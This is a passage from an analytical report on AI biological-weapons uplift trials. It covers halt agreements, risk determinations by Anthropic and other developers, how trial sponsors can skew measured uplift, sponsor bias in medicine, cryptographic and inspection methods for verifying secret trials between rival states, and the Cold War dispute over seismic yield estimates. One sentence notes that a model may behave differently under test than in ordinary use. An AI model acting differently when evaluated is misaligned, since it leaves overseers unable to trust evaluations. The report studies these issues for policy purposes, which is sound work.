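An agreement that uses sequential testing must also assign the burden of proof. It must specify what happens to training while the trial is undecided, and what happens if the trial reaches its maximum size without an answer. If training continues in the meantime, a developer benefits from every delay, but if it stops, slow recruitment has the same effect as a halt.

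### When the rules change during a trial

Agreeing on a rule in advance is not enough if organisers can later redefine success. Hong and colleagues recorded several changes to their plan, all made before they knew which participants were in which arm. Besides relaxing the liquid-handling standard, they cut the amount of DNA required for one task to a fifth before anyone had submitted a sample, to match the capacity of the kits they supplied. After the trial, they also lowered the virus standard to a fifth of the original figure. They had supplied only small volumes of one material, and set the new level to match what their own staff could produce.

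The switch to Fisher's exact test came in the detailed analysis plan, which the researchers registered after the trial had started.

These changes seem sensible. If even the staff could not have met the original virus standard with the materials supplied, almost every participant would have failed it. The researchers also made the changes before unblinding, so they could not deliberately favour either arm.

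But changing the success standard can still decide whether training stops, even if the researchers don't know who was in which arm. Suppose that only two people in each arm had completed the core tasks under the original virus standard. The risk ratio would then have been about 1, with a 95% interval extending above 5. Under a rule that halts training unless the trial excludes a tripling of the success rate, that result would have required a halt, while the published result, with nine successes, would let training continue. An easier standard produces more successes, which narrows the interval.

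Kelly and colleagues would forbid changes to outcome measures during a study. Where a change is unavoidable, they want researchers to report the results under both versions. That is good practice for a journal article, but under a halt agreement the two versions could lead to opposite decisions, so the agreement would have to say which one counts. It could reasonably keep the original measure unless every party approves the change before unblinding. Equipment failures and supply problems will happen in any eight-week laboratory study, so the parties would also need someone available to rule on requests to change a measure within days.

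### How developers have decided in practice

Anthropic's experience is the closest thing to a test of these rules. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company bore the burden of proof. According to *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below one.

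In May 2025 Anthropic applied this to Claude Opus 4. It had not determined that the model needed the stricter safeguards but could not clearly rule that out, so it adopted them as a precaution. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked whether the company's tests supported the decision. The tests were weak evidence that Opus 4 was dangerous, but the policy didn't require proof of danger, and a company that cannot show its model is safe has a good case for adding filters.

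Evidence that justifies safeguards may not justify a halt, because an unnecessary halt does much more harm than unnecessary safeguards. Suppose unnecessary safeguards do 1 unit of harm, an unnecessary halt does 100, and failing to act on dangerous uplift does 1,000. Safeguards are then justified when the probability of dangerous uplift is above about 0.1%, and a halt when it is above about 9%. If the probability is 7%, the developer should add the safeguards and keep training. The example is simplified, since safeguards prevent only some of the harm from dangerous uplift, but it shows why a precautionary rule can be easy to follow for a release and hard to follow for training.

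In February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped an earlier commitment to pause development in some circumstances, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. People disagree about how firm that commitment had been. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant says that Anthropic employees told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Another accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it would pause unilaterally.

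Anthropic (2026) says it adopted the new policy partly because capability thresholds proved much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results aren't strong evidence that the risk is high either. The company says it supported an extensive wet-lab trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time it finished. It also cites political resistance to regulation and higher-level safeguards that no company could put in place alone.

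Anthropic says it could add safeguards because of its own doubts, but that those doubts made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. A halt agreement would face the same difficulty whenever a trial result was unclear, unless the parties had already agreed to halt in that case.

### What uplift figures did these decisions use?

The decision on Opus 4 comes with an uplift figure, the 2.53-fold gain in marks for a written plan to acquire a biological weapon. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group in the trial had eight to ten people, who had up to two days to write a plan, and that the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The same review listed no human uplift trial for the other six developers it covered, although OpenAI had published one in 2024. Gupta and colleagues report a ratio of 1.70 for a second model, Claude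 Sonnet 4, and describe the analysis as a comparison of ratios, with no significance test.

Anthropic's more recent decisions use two thresholds. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It crosses CB-2 if it can help well-resourced teams create new ones, at a level that could replace scarce experts. *Section 2* and *CB Threat Models*, two sets of notes on the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, report that the model had probably crossed CB-1 but not CB-2. The evidence on CB-2 included an uplift trial in which experts graded participants' plans. More qualitative evidence included the model's tendency to overcomplicate experiments and its difficulty in telling workable approaches from unworkable ones.

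Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5 in June 2026, but with less confidence. *Claude Fable 5*, which also covers Mythos 5, calls the finding on CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, Anthropic again treated a model, Claude Opus 5, as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic said Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but acknowledged some uncertainty.

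Words such as "significantly" and "limited" leave a lot of room for judgement, as do other companies' policies. Gupta and colleagues compared the safety frameworks of five developers and found that only Amazon's threshold required a model to help people produce and deploy these weapons reliably.

A risk determination can depend heavily on a few people's judgement. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably does not cross CB-2. But it notes that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human evaluations, and that only three assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. It also found no sign that Anthropic had asked outsiders to check this part of its assessment, although the company had done so for some other risks.

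The reviewers were also concerned about one automated test that compared the model with human specialists. They estimated that the humans had two to ten times as many resources as the model. If so, the test may have understated what the model could do.

METR advises developers to think in advance about which trial results would trigger stronger safeguards. For a halt, the parties would also have to publish the margin, the test and the default decision. Otherwise, two governments could disagree about whether a finding of "limited" uplift meant training had to stop.

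## How could a trial's sponsor push the result up or down?

Even when the margin, the test and the default decision are agreed in advance, a sponsor can raise or lower the measured uplift without falsifying data, because it, or the team it pays, decides which model to test, who uses it, for how long and against what comparison. Few of these decisions have a single right answer, so a biased choice can look much like an honest one.

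### Choices that change the result

| Choice | Tends to lower measured uplift | Tends to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | An older or weaker model | The newest model, including an unreleased one |
| Refusals | Safeguards on | Safeguards off |
| User training | A short introduction or none | Weeks of practice on similar tasks |
| Tools | A plain chat window | Search, image analysis and software that acts for the user |
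| Participants | People new to AI, or experts who need no help | People with some biology and a lot of practice with AI |
| Internet arm | Other AI models or human advice allowed | No AI and nobody to ask |
| Time | Too little for anyone to finish | Enough for the AI arm but not for the internet arm |
| Endpoint | So easy or so hard that both arms do about equally well | Very hard without a model but feasible with one |
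| Graders | People who know who had the model and doubt that it helps | People who reward fluent, well-organised text |

A longer trial gives participants more attempts, which can widen the gap between the arms at first but eventually narrows it. If a model raises the chance of success per attempt from 10% to 20%, nearly everyone in both arms has succeeded after 50 attempts, and the gap is half a percentage point. A sponsor that wants a low figure can therefore stop the trial very early or let it run for a very long time.

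A sponsor can easily shrink the measured effect by giving the internet arm more help. Paskov and colleagues found that some studies limit this arm to basic search, while others give it alternative software or even human experts. Lax enforcement of the ban on AI use in this arm also shrinks the measured effect. If a model raises success from 10% to 20%, and a quarter of the internet arm secretly uses it, that arm's success rate rises to 12.5% and the risk ratio falls from 2 to 1.6. In Active Site's trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet arm admitted to occasional AI use, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues logged all use of models on their own platform, but could not rule out that people in the control group used models elsewhere.

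Graders can affect the result more when participants produce text than when a machine measures the outcome, for example by counting living cells. Zhang and colleagues found that answers written with models were about 38 words longer and more often set out as step-by-step lists. A grader could guess from this who had used a model, even without being told, and might give credit for the neat layout.

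How to score refusals is also debatable. When Zhang and colleagues tested models alone on the long virology tasks, they scored a refusal as zero. That makes sense for estimating how much the public version will help an ordinary user, but it would understate the help available to someone who had stolen the model and removed its safeguards.

A sponsor could shift the result through several small choices and give a respectable reason for each. If four choices each lower the measured risk ratio by 15%, a true ratio of 3 is measured as about 1.6, and a model well above a twofold threshold appears to be below it. A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, which could shift the result either way.

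### Did participants get the most out of the models?

The existing trials suggest that weak elicitation can hide much of a model's ability. On a molecular biology test in Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone scored 49%, while novices who could consult models scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, the figures were 61% and 42%. A participant who copied the better model's answers would have scored well above the average participant.

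Participants often hesitated to rely on the models. Of those with access to models, 83% tried to verify the models' answers, and 52% expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Zhang and colleagues think that relying on the models too little may partly explain the low scores. The study also limited participants to one request an hour on a tool that writes detailed research reports, which may have lowered their scores a little further.

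The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard short questions. Novices with models scored 28%, compared with 21% for the best model alone. This is weak evidence that users can improve on a model, because some participants found questions from the test posted in full online. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on it early for that reason.

In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, even though the four-hour course before the trial included exercises on models' vision tools. A critic of the developer could argue that participants like these would have done much better with proper coaching.

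But people who used the models more did not clearly do better. Hong and colleagues estimated that heavier use had an odds ratio of 1.39 for success at cell culture (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). For uploading more images, the odds ratio was 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52). This is only weak evidence against the idea that more use means more uplift, because the intervals are wide and the comparison covers only one task.

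The quality of the advice is a better explanation. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models often misled participants about DNA assembly and that a 2026 model avoided several of the same errors. Asking a model more questions does little good if it keeps recommending the wrong fragments, and a course that taught people to trust it could have lowered their success. With a more accurate model, the same course would probably help. User training can therefore bias the result in either direction, and an organiser can't judge how much training is enough without knowing how reliable the model is on the task.

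### Who gains from a high or a low figure?

The developer or state with the leading model usually gains from a low uplift figure, because it would lose the most from a halt. A rival that is behind may gain from a high figure, depending on whose training the halt stops. If it stops everyone's, the rival stays in second place and might prefer to keep racing.

The developer's incentives also depend on the decision rule. If training halts only when uplift is statistically significant, a developer benefits from a small, noisy trial. If training must stop unless the trial rules out a twofold uplift, the developer needs a large, precise trial. This is an advantage of putting the burden of proof on the developer, but it doesn't fix weak elicitation, because a large trial of badly trained users would give a precise estimate that is too low.

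Funders and evaluators also have interests. An organisation that raises money to prevent biological attacks may find it awkward to report that models add little, and an evaluator that depends on developers for access may hesitate to report a large effect. Zhang and colleagues' study, which reported one of the largest effects, came from Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, and SecureBio, which created one of the tests. These ties don't show that the result is wrong, but a government looking for a reason to reject a trial will usually find one in its list of funders and authors.

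The sponsor's biggest choice may be whether to run the trial at all. For *Influence and management of conflicts of interest in randomised clinical trials*, Østengaard, Lundh and colleagues (2020) interviewed 20 experienced medical researchers. One thought that conflicts of interest did the most damage by influencing which studies get done. An AI developer could likewise pay for trials only of tasks on which it expects its model to be useless.

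### What medicine shows about sponsors

Companies have long paid for trials of their own drugs, so medicine has much more evidence than AI does about how sponsors affect results. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). They also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often, and their conclusions agreed with their results less often.

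The sponsored studies did not look worse on the usual checks, such as patient assignment and follow-up, and their blinding was better. Lundh and colleagues conclude that there is an industry bias those checks don't detect. The same checks would also miss most elicitation choices. A trial can assign people at random and still compare a badly used model with an unusually good internet arm.

Part of the gap might exist because companies test products that are more likely to work. Later research has tried to account for this by comparing trials of similar treatments. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues combined eight such studies, covering 2,725 trials, in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (2023). Effects were about 5% larger on average in commercially funded trials, a difference that could be due to chance. But they were 12% larger (3% to 21%)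 in trials where there was a high risk that the funder had influenced the trial. The researchers planned this comparison in advance but still want others to confirm it.

In *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues also found effects about 10% larger in commercially funded trials. This was a preliminary analysis of roughly a fifth of the data from a larger project. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of widely cited trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those funded by industry and other sources.

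Sponsorship doesn't always inflate the measured effect. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* covers animal research on cholesterol-lowering drugs. Studies without industry money found larger benefits, yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies had conclusions favourable to the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 others.

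This evidence applies only partly to uplift trials, because a drug company usually wants to show that its product has a large effect, while a developer wants to show that its product has a small one. A developer is more like a drug company testing for side effects, but the evidence for that case is poor. Lundh and colleagues found only four papers on harms, with a ratio of 1.37 and a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93.

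The size of the bias found in medical trials may not carry over to uplift trials either. At Active Site's base rate, lowering a true odds ratio of 2 by 12% would reduce the AI arm's success rate from 12.4% to about 11.1% and the risk ratio from 1.9 to 1.7. This change is far smaller than the random error in a trial with 77 people per arm, but recruiting more people reduces only the random error, so the bias matters more in the large trials that a halt would require. The bias could also be much larger than 12%, since an uplift trial's sponsor can test last year's model or leave participants to work out how to use it, options that sponsors of drug trials don't have.

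Medical researchers could measure sponsor bias because they had thousands of trials to compare, many of them independent. There has been only one large wet-lab uplift trial, so nobody can yet say how much its funding affected the result.

### How Active Site limited its funders' influence

The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation helped pay for Active Site's trial. The Forum and Sentinel Bio also held two of the ten seats on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues report that the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it or over how the team ran the trial.

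The team protected the later stages of the trial well. An independent statistician assigned people to the arms at preregistered times, using a program that drew on a public source of random numbers, so outsiders can check the draw. This would have prevented an abuse that a researcher described to Østengaard and colleagues, in which surgeons opened the assignment envelopes early and gave younger patients the treatment the surgeons favoured. Two coordinators collected the participants' samples, and the team mixed samples from both arms before anyone assessed them. The registered plan and the analysis code are public.

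These safeguards make it hard to bias a result after the design is complete. They protect less against a biased design, because registering a choice doesn't show that it was fair. Staff from six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, helped with the design and operations. Some cooperation was probably unavoidable because the models ran without their safety classifiers, but a rival government could object to it.

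The design shows no clear sign of favouring the developers. Removing the classifiers, choosing models with strong benchmark scores and denying the internet arm any AI should all have raised measured uplift. The short training course and the ban on study outside the laboratory probably lowered it. Participants could also choose among three developers' models, so the trial did not test one company's product alone. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that more proficient novices might have achieved more.

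### Which remedies would help?

Keeping the sponsor out of the design seems to matter more than where the money comes from. Nejstgaard and colleagues' 2023 review linked larger effects to funder influence, but not clearly to commercial funding by itself. Researchers interviewed by Østengaard and colleagues described excluding funders from design and analysis, appointing independent committees, and signing contracts that guarantee full access to the data.

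Under the same principle, an independent elicitation team could make the choices that matter most in an uplift trial. The team would select the tools, write the training course and coach the AI arm, and its pay would not depend on the result. An agreement could also require a check before the main trial. If the model alone scores 60% on the computer-based steps but trained participants using it score only 30%, the training has not worked and the team should improve it. Qualified people would be hard to find, because much of the relevant skill is inside the companies whose models are being tested. The team might also coach participants too well, to a level that few attackers would reach.

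Opposing parties could write the protocol together, before anyone knows the result. Each would have to state which model, users and comparison group it would accept. Where they can't agree, the trial can include both versions, for example one AI arm whose participants get four hours of training and another whose participants get four weeks. This would show how much the disputed choice matters, but at Active Site's base rate, each extra arm needs about 320 people to detect a doubling of that rate. A party that benefits from delay could keep arguing over the protocol, so the negotiations would need a deadline and a default design.

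Pooled funding weakens the tie between a trial and any one company. Developers could pay a fixed levy, regardless of the findings, into a fund that chooses the evaluators. But if every contributor wants trials to find low uplift, pooling their money doesn't cancel the bias. The fund would need contributors with opposing interests, or managers who don't answer to any of them.

Published elicitation standards would leave the sponsor with fewer choices. Kelly and colleagues offer 33 guidelines for AI trials, including using a fixed model version and checking whether participants follow the rules on AI use. They also propose levels of openness, in which researchers first disclose what they did, then share their data and code, and then let an independent party confirm that the code produces the published results. People interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested shared sets of tasks and standard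 packages of resources for comparison groups. One complained that developers' reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week.

Standards are probably the cheapest of these remedies and the easiest to enforce, since an outsider can check whether a trial followed them. However, they would go out of date quickly. If a standard were written for chat windows, a developer testing a model that can operate laboratory equipment could follow every rule and still get a misleadingly low figure for uplift. A standard should therefore require the strongest tools available at the time of the trial instead of listing particular ones.

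Publication rights need protection as well, especially when the sponsor is a government. One researcher told Østengaard and colleagues that health departments had wanted the power to veto papers whose results they disliked. An expert told Paskov and colleagues that contracts can secure publishing rights, but Paskov and colleagues note that whether researchers can get such terms depends on how much power they have. An evaluator that relies on one developer for access to its next model, or on one ministry for its next grant, has little power to insist on them.

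## Can a rival state believe results it is not allowed to see?

A rival state has only partial grounds for believing results it is not allowed to see. Cryptography and outside inspection can show that nobody altered a trial's records, but not that participants tried their best or worked without secret help. A government that suspects the sponsor of staging the trial can therefore reject the result even if its records are unaltered.

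To check an uplift trial properly, a rival would want the protocol, the participants' conversations with the model, the raw scores and access to the model itself. The conversations may contain the model's most useful weapons advice, and access to the model would show how far ahead the developer is. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that verification could strengthen a rival by uncovering unknown properties of a model, or expose sensitive details of a country's hardware.

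Using harmless tasks reduces the conflict. Active Site could describe its laboratory tasks and success standards in a public paper, while Amazon could hardly have published some 350 attack plans. But both trials produced conversations with models that had fewer safeguards than the public versions, and those conversations are hard to release even when the task is harmless.

### What organisers publish and what they keep back

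Nine of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were public, four were under review and three will probably stay secret. The share of secret studies in the whole field may be higher, because only one person from an AI company agreed to an interview, despite repeated requests.

Active Site is the most open of the wet-lab organisers. Hong and colleagues published the registered plan, the statistical analysis plan, the analysis code and the program that assigned participants to arms. Their list of public materials does not include participants' conversations, laboratory notebooks or individual results.

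RAND and SecureBio had to read the notebooks and conversations to find that the original coding of DNA requests was misleading. A rival state with only the public files could not have discovered this.

The UK's AI Security Institute has made stronger claims. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write feasible protocols for recreating a virus when they had a model as when they had only the internet. The institute also said its internal studies showed that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Transformer's article gives no sample sizes or success rates for either finding. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines two years of research on more than 30 systems, and Hong and colleagues cite it among wet-lab studies that were small, short or both.

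A rival state can learn very little from a risk ratio reported without a sample size. If five of ten people succeed with a model and one of ten succeeds without it, the risk ratio is 5, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 36. With 500 people per arm and the same success rates, the interval is 3.8 to 6.6.

Developers disclose some details of their trials and withhold others. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 says that the comparison group in the company's trial of weapons planning had "2023 level online resources". Paskov and colleagues cite that report as an example of one that omits key methods for safety reasons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* argues that such a trial may be of limited value if outsiders can't examine its methods.

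### What a reporting standard can fix

STREAM (Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) was developed in consultation with 23 experts and has 28 criteria. They cover the threat a test addresses, how the test works, how the developer drew out the model's abilities, the results, the comparison with humans and the conclusions. A developer that withholds a sensitive detail can still get credit if it shows the detail to an independent body that vouches for it in the report.

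The first version of the standard applies to chemical and biological benchmarks. Its advice on uplift trials is provisional and appears only in an appendix. It recommends reporting details such as how organisers chose the task and recruited participants, what AI training they gave them, whether safeguards were on and what they did to prevent cheating. Scores are based only on the reporting, so a badly flawed test can get full marks if the developer describes it completely. A complete description still helps a rival state judge the flaws for itself.

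*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria compared, eight were met in full by at least one report, another eight were met only in part, and seven were not met by any. No report gave an example question, full details of elicitation or a clear statement of what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Without that statement, a rival can't tell whether any result would have led the developer to call its model dangerous.

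A report can mislead by omitting details even when every number in it is correct. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single right answer. On a harder version, where the model must find every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Reed and colleagues note that the test's creators recommended the harder version only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI may not have chosen the easier version deliberately.

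The review covers only three reports, all from spring 2025, and all three reviewers had helped write the standard. They thought developers' reports were becoming more detailed.

### How to check a result without publishing it

Organisers can use a sealed commitment to prove that they haven't changed a secret trial protocol. Before the trial, they run the protocol through a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short code, and publish the code. Nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the protocol, but changing one character of the protocol would change the code. Inspectors who later see the protocol can hash it themselves and compare the codes. If the codes match, the organisers did not rewrite the protocol after seeing the results.

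A rival could work out the contents of a very short sealed file. If the file contained only the number of successes among 77 people, the rival could compute the codes for all 78 possibilities and see which one matched. Adding a long random string to the file prevents this, as long as the string stays secret until the inspection.

Organisers could also seal each participant's results on the day they record them, then let inspectors open a random sample. If someone reported ten of 153 results differently from the sealed records, opening 20 records would expose at least one alteration about 76% of the time. A single alteration would go undetected 87% of the time, and in a trial with nine successes, one result can determine which arm did better. Inspectors would therefore need to see nearly all the outcomes, although they could leave most of the conversations sealed.

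Sealing cannot reveal a trial that the sponsor never mentions. A sponsor that secretly runs three trials has a 95% chance of getting at least one non-significant result to show, if the model really doubles the odds of success and each trial has 36% power to detect this, as Active Site's trial did.

Public randomness can prove that organisers did not choose who got the model. Active Site took its random numbers from a beacon run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Because the team had registered the draw times in advance, it could not make several draws and keep the best. Anyone with the list of participants can rerun the assignment program and check the result. The organisers also need to seal the list before the draw, because otherwise they could reorder it once they knew the numbers.

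A Chinese official might reasonably distrust random numbers from a US government agency. The two governments could instead each seal a secret number, then open both and combine them. Neither could control the outcome, because each would commit to its number before seeing the other's. A government could still refuse to open its number if it disliked the result, so the rules would need to penalize refusal.

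Under tiered disclosure, the public could see the design, the success counts and the code; vetted specialists from the rival state could also see the tasks with dangerous details removed; and a few inspectors could read everything. Anyone could confirm that the counts produce the reported risk ratio, and the specialists could judge whether the tasks were reasonable, but everyone except the inspectors would have to take the counts on trust. Published verification codes would let readers confirm that they had received parts of the same sealed files.

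A rival's own experts could check the summary against the records in a secure room without phones or a network connection, and report only the answers to agreed questions, such as whether the number of successes is correct. But they would remember some of what they read, and a biologist able to judge a weapons-related conversation is well placed to learn from it.

A developer could put its model in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's owner and can certify which program it ran. A rival could add its test questions, without either side seeing the other's files. The certificate could prove that the tested model is the one the developer actually uses. In an uplift trial, it could show that the sponsor had not secretly given participants a weaker model.

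*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this approach as nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, but says existing hardware may not be secure enough for use between states. The protected mode on Nvidia's H100 chips then worked on only one chip at a time, while the largest models need many. Secure hardware also can't make a poor test informative, and according to the paper, evaluation science will probably have to improve substantially before it can offer strong guarantees between countries.

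States can avoid much of this machinery by using a trusted third party. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a "Prover", which may be a government, and a "Verifier", which checks the Prover's claims and may be a government body or an outside organisation. It notes that nuclear inspection also separates checking from punishment. The International Atomic Energy Agency verifies compliance and mainly refers apparent violations to states.

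A third party could examine the full records and publish only a verdict. This is probably the most practical option, but the verdict proves only that the third party was satisfied. STREAM suggests government AI institutes for the role. That may reassure the public at home, but a rival will see another country's institute as part of that country's government. A rival would have similar doubts about Active Site's advisory board, which includes its two funders' representatives.

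### What intact records cannot show

A sponsor can rig a trial before anyone seals a record, by coaching people in the AI arm at home or telling them not to try very hard. Their samples and conversations would still be genuine, and every code would match.

Rigging a trial might take very few people. In Active Site's trial, 4 people in the AI arm completed the tasks, compared with 5 in the other arm. If coaching had helped nine more people in the AI arm complete them, the result would have been 13 against 5, which is statistically significant on the trial's one-sided test. If one of those 13 had then deliberately spoiled a sample, the result would not have been significant.

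Some records give evidence about effort. Active Site's participants attended 37 of 39 sessions on average, and people in the AI arm sent about 23 prompts a day. In surveys, both arms reported similar levels of effort and frustration. It would be hard to fake these records across 153 people without someone revealing it. But a sponsor would need to influence only a few participants, and a person can attend every session without making a full effort.

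Active Site monitored the devices that participants used in the laboratory, but outside the sessions it relied largely on rules and exit surveys. That is reasonable when participants have no strong motive to cheat. A rival government might assume that some did have a motive, especially if they worked for the sponsor, as participants did in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a study at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. STREAM warns that colleagues may also help each other in ways that distort a study.

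Inspectors could watch the sessions and interview participants in private, which would make coaching riskier but not rule it out. If the tasks are harmless, the rival could also repeat the trial with its own volunteers. The rival would then know how they had prepared, but would need access to the same model.

### When is a finding against the sponsor's interest believable?

A rival may suspect the sponsor of raising a false alarm to stop the rival's programme before it catches up, or of giving false reassurance to keep its own programme running. Companies have given false reassurance before. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

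One reply is that a rival should believe a result that hurts the sponsor. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a model gives dangerous uplift. It also thinks that an honest trial would detect dangerous uplift 90% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time. The table shows how likely the rival should think dangerous uplift is after the sponsor's announcement:

| Rival's view of the sponsor | After an alarm | After a reassurance |
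|---|---|---|
| It reports whatever it finds | 89% | 4% |
| 50% chance that it would raise an alarm whatever it found | 44% | 4% |
| 50% chance that it would give reassurance whatever it found | 89% | 19% |

A rival state's suspicion weakens only the announcement it thinks the sponsor wants to make. If the rival expects false reassurance, a warning is as convincing as one from an honest sponsor, because a sponsor determined to reassure would never have issued it.

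This reasoning works only if the rival knows what the sponsor wants. A leading state seems to hurt itself by raising an alarm about its own model, but a halt that applies to everyone could preserve its lead. The state might also plan to keep training in secret. A developer that calls its model dangerous may hope to attract customers who want a powerful model, or to bring in rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

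A sponsor can make its warning more believable by accepting a loss, for example by halting its own training before asking anyone else to stop. The rival would still have to verify the halt and rule out the possibility that the sponsor needed a pause anyway.

Anthropic had little obvious reason to exaggerate the gain it reported from Opus 4, but the trial was very small. A rival state could accept that the company believed its result and still consider the evidence too weak to justify halting its own training.

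## How have states settled disputed evidence about weapons before?

States have usually settled disputes over weapons evidence slowly, and often only after a change of leader or policy made a settlement possible. Better evidence helped, but it rarely persuaded a government that had reasons to reject it. The closest precedent for an uplift threshold is the long dispute over the size of Soviet nuclear tests. Both sides accepted a numerical limit but disagreed about how to measure the tests against it.

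### A limit of 150 kilotons

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It barred the United States and the Soviet Union from underground nuclear weapons tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993), the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. They think the United States most likely chose 150 because that limit barely affected its weapons programme.

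Each country planned to estimate the other's yields from seismic waves. Seismologists measured the magnitude of the P waves, usually the first to reach a recording station, and converted it into a yield with a formula based on explosions of known yield. The US formula relied on American tests in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara.

The rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of an explosion's energy. The rock under Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, is cold and solid and transmits the energy well. A Soviet test therefore looked larger from a distance than a Nevada test of the same yield. Seismologists call this difference the bias between the sites. US scientists had seen a similar effect in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

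Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give a formula for large explosions in Nevada. With a correction $b$ for the bias, it becomes:

$$\log_{10} q = 1.25\,(m - b) - 4.95$$

Here $q$ is the yield in kilotons and $m$ is the P-wave magnitude. In the years after 1976, the largest Soviet tests reached a magnitude of about 6.2. The estimated yield of such a test depends heavily on the correction:

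| Correction for bias | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 630 kilotons |
| 0.20, the value the US government adopted in 1977 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.45, Evernden and Marsh's estimate for Semipalatinsk | 173 kilotons |

### Did the Soviet Union cheat?

When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction. But it recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, so that the centre would be unlikely to underestimate a Soviet test. This made the centre less likely to miss a violation but more likely to report one that hadn't happened. During the 1980s, US officials repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

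Supporters of the accusation distrusted the correction. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* presents the correction as the Carter administration's way of avoiding a confrontation, because it lowered yield estimates of 300 kilotons to within the limit.

The evidence mostly suggests that the Soviet Union obeyed the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates of yield above the limit. The same methods put about as many American tests over it. Random error would produce this pattern if both countries tested up to the limit and obeyed it. Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that designs US nuclear weapons, was among the first to conclude that the Soviet tests were consistent with compliance, although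 it had little to gain from defending limits on testing.

A few slight breaches remain possible, because even with Evernden and Marsh's larger correction, the five biggest tests at Semipalatinsk averaged about 175 kilotons. The main accounts clearing the Soviet Union are less independent than they look. Van der Vink directed the congressional study, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that ran seismic stations near Semipalatinsk with Soviet scientists.

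Officials and their critics also disagreed about what the measurement error meant. The government said its estimates were accurate to within a factor of 2, so that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons could therefore have had a yield of up to 300. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that a 300-kiloton test would measure 150 or less only about once in 40 times, and that three such tests would all measure 150 or less only about once in 64,000 times.

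The figure of 64,000 is too reassuring because it treats the errors in the three tests as independent. The same study attributes most of the uncertainty to the bias, which shifts every estimate from a site in the same direction. If the correction were too large, a country could repeatedly exceed the limit without appearing to. It couldn't rely on random error in the same way, because that might make the next test look larger than it was.

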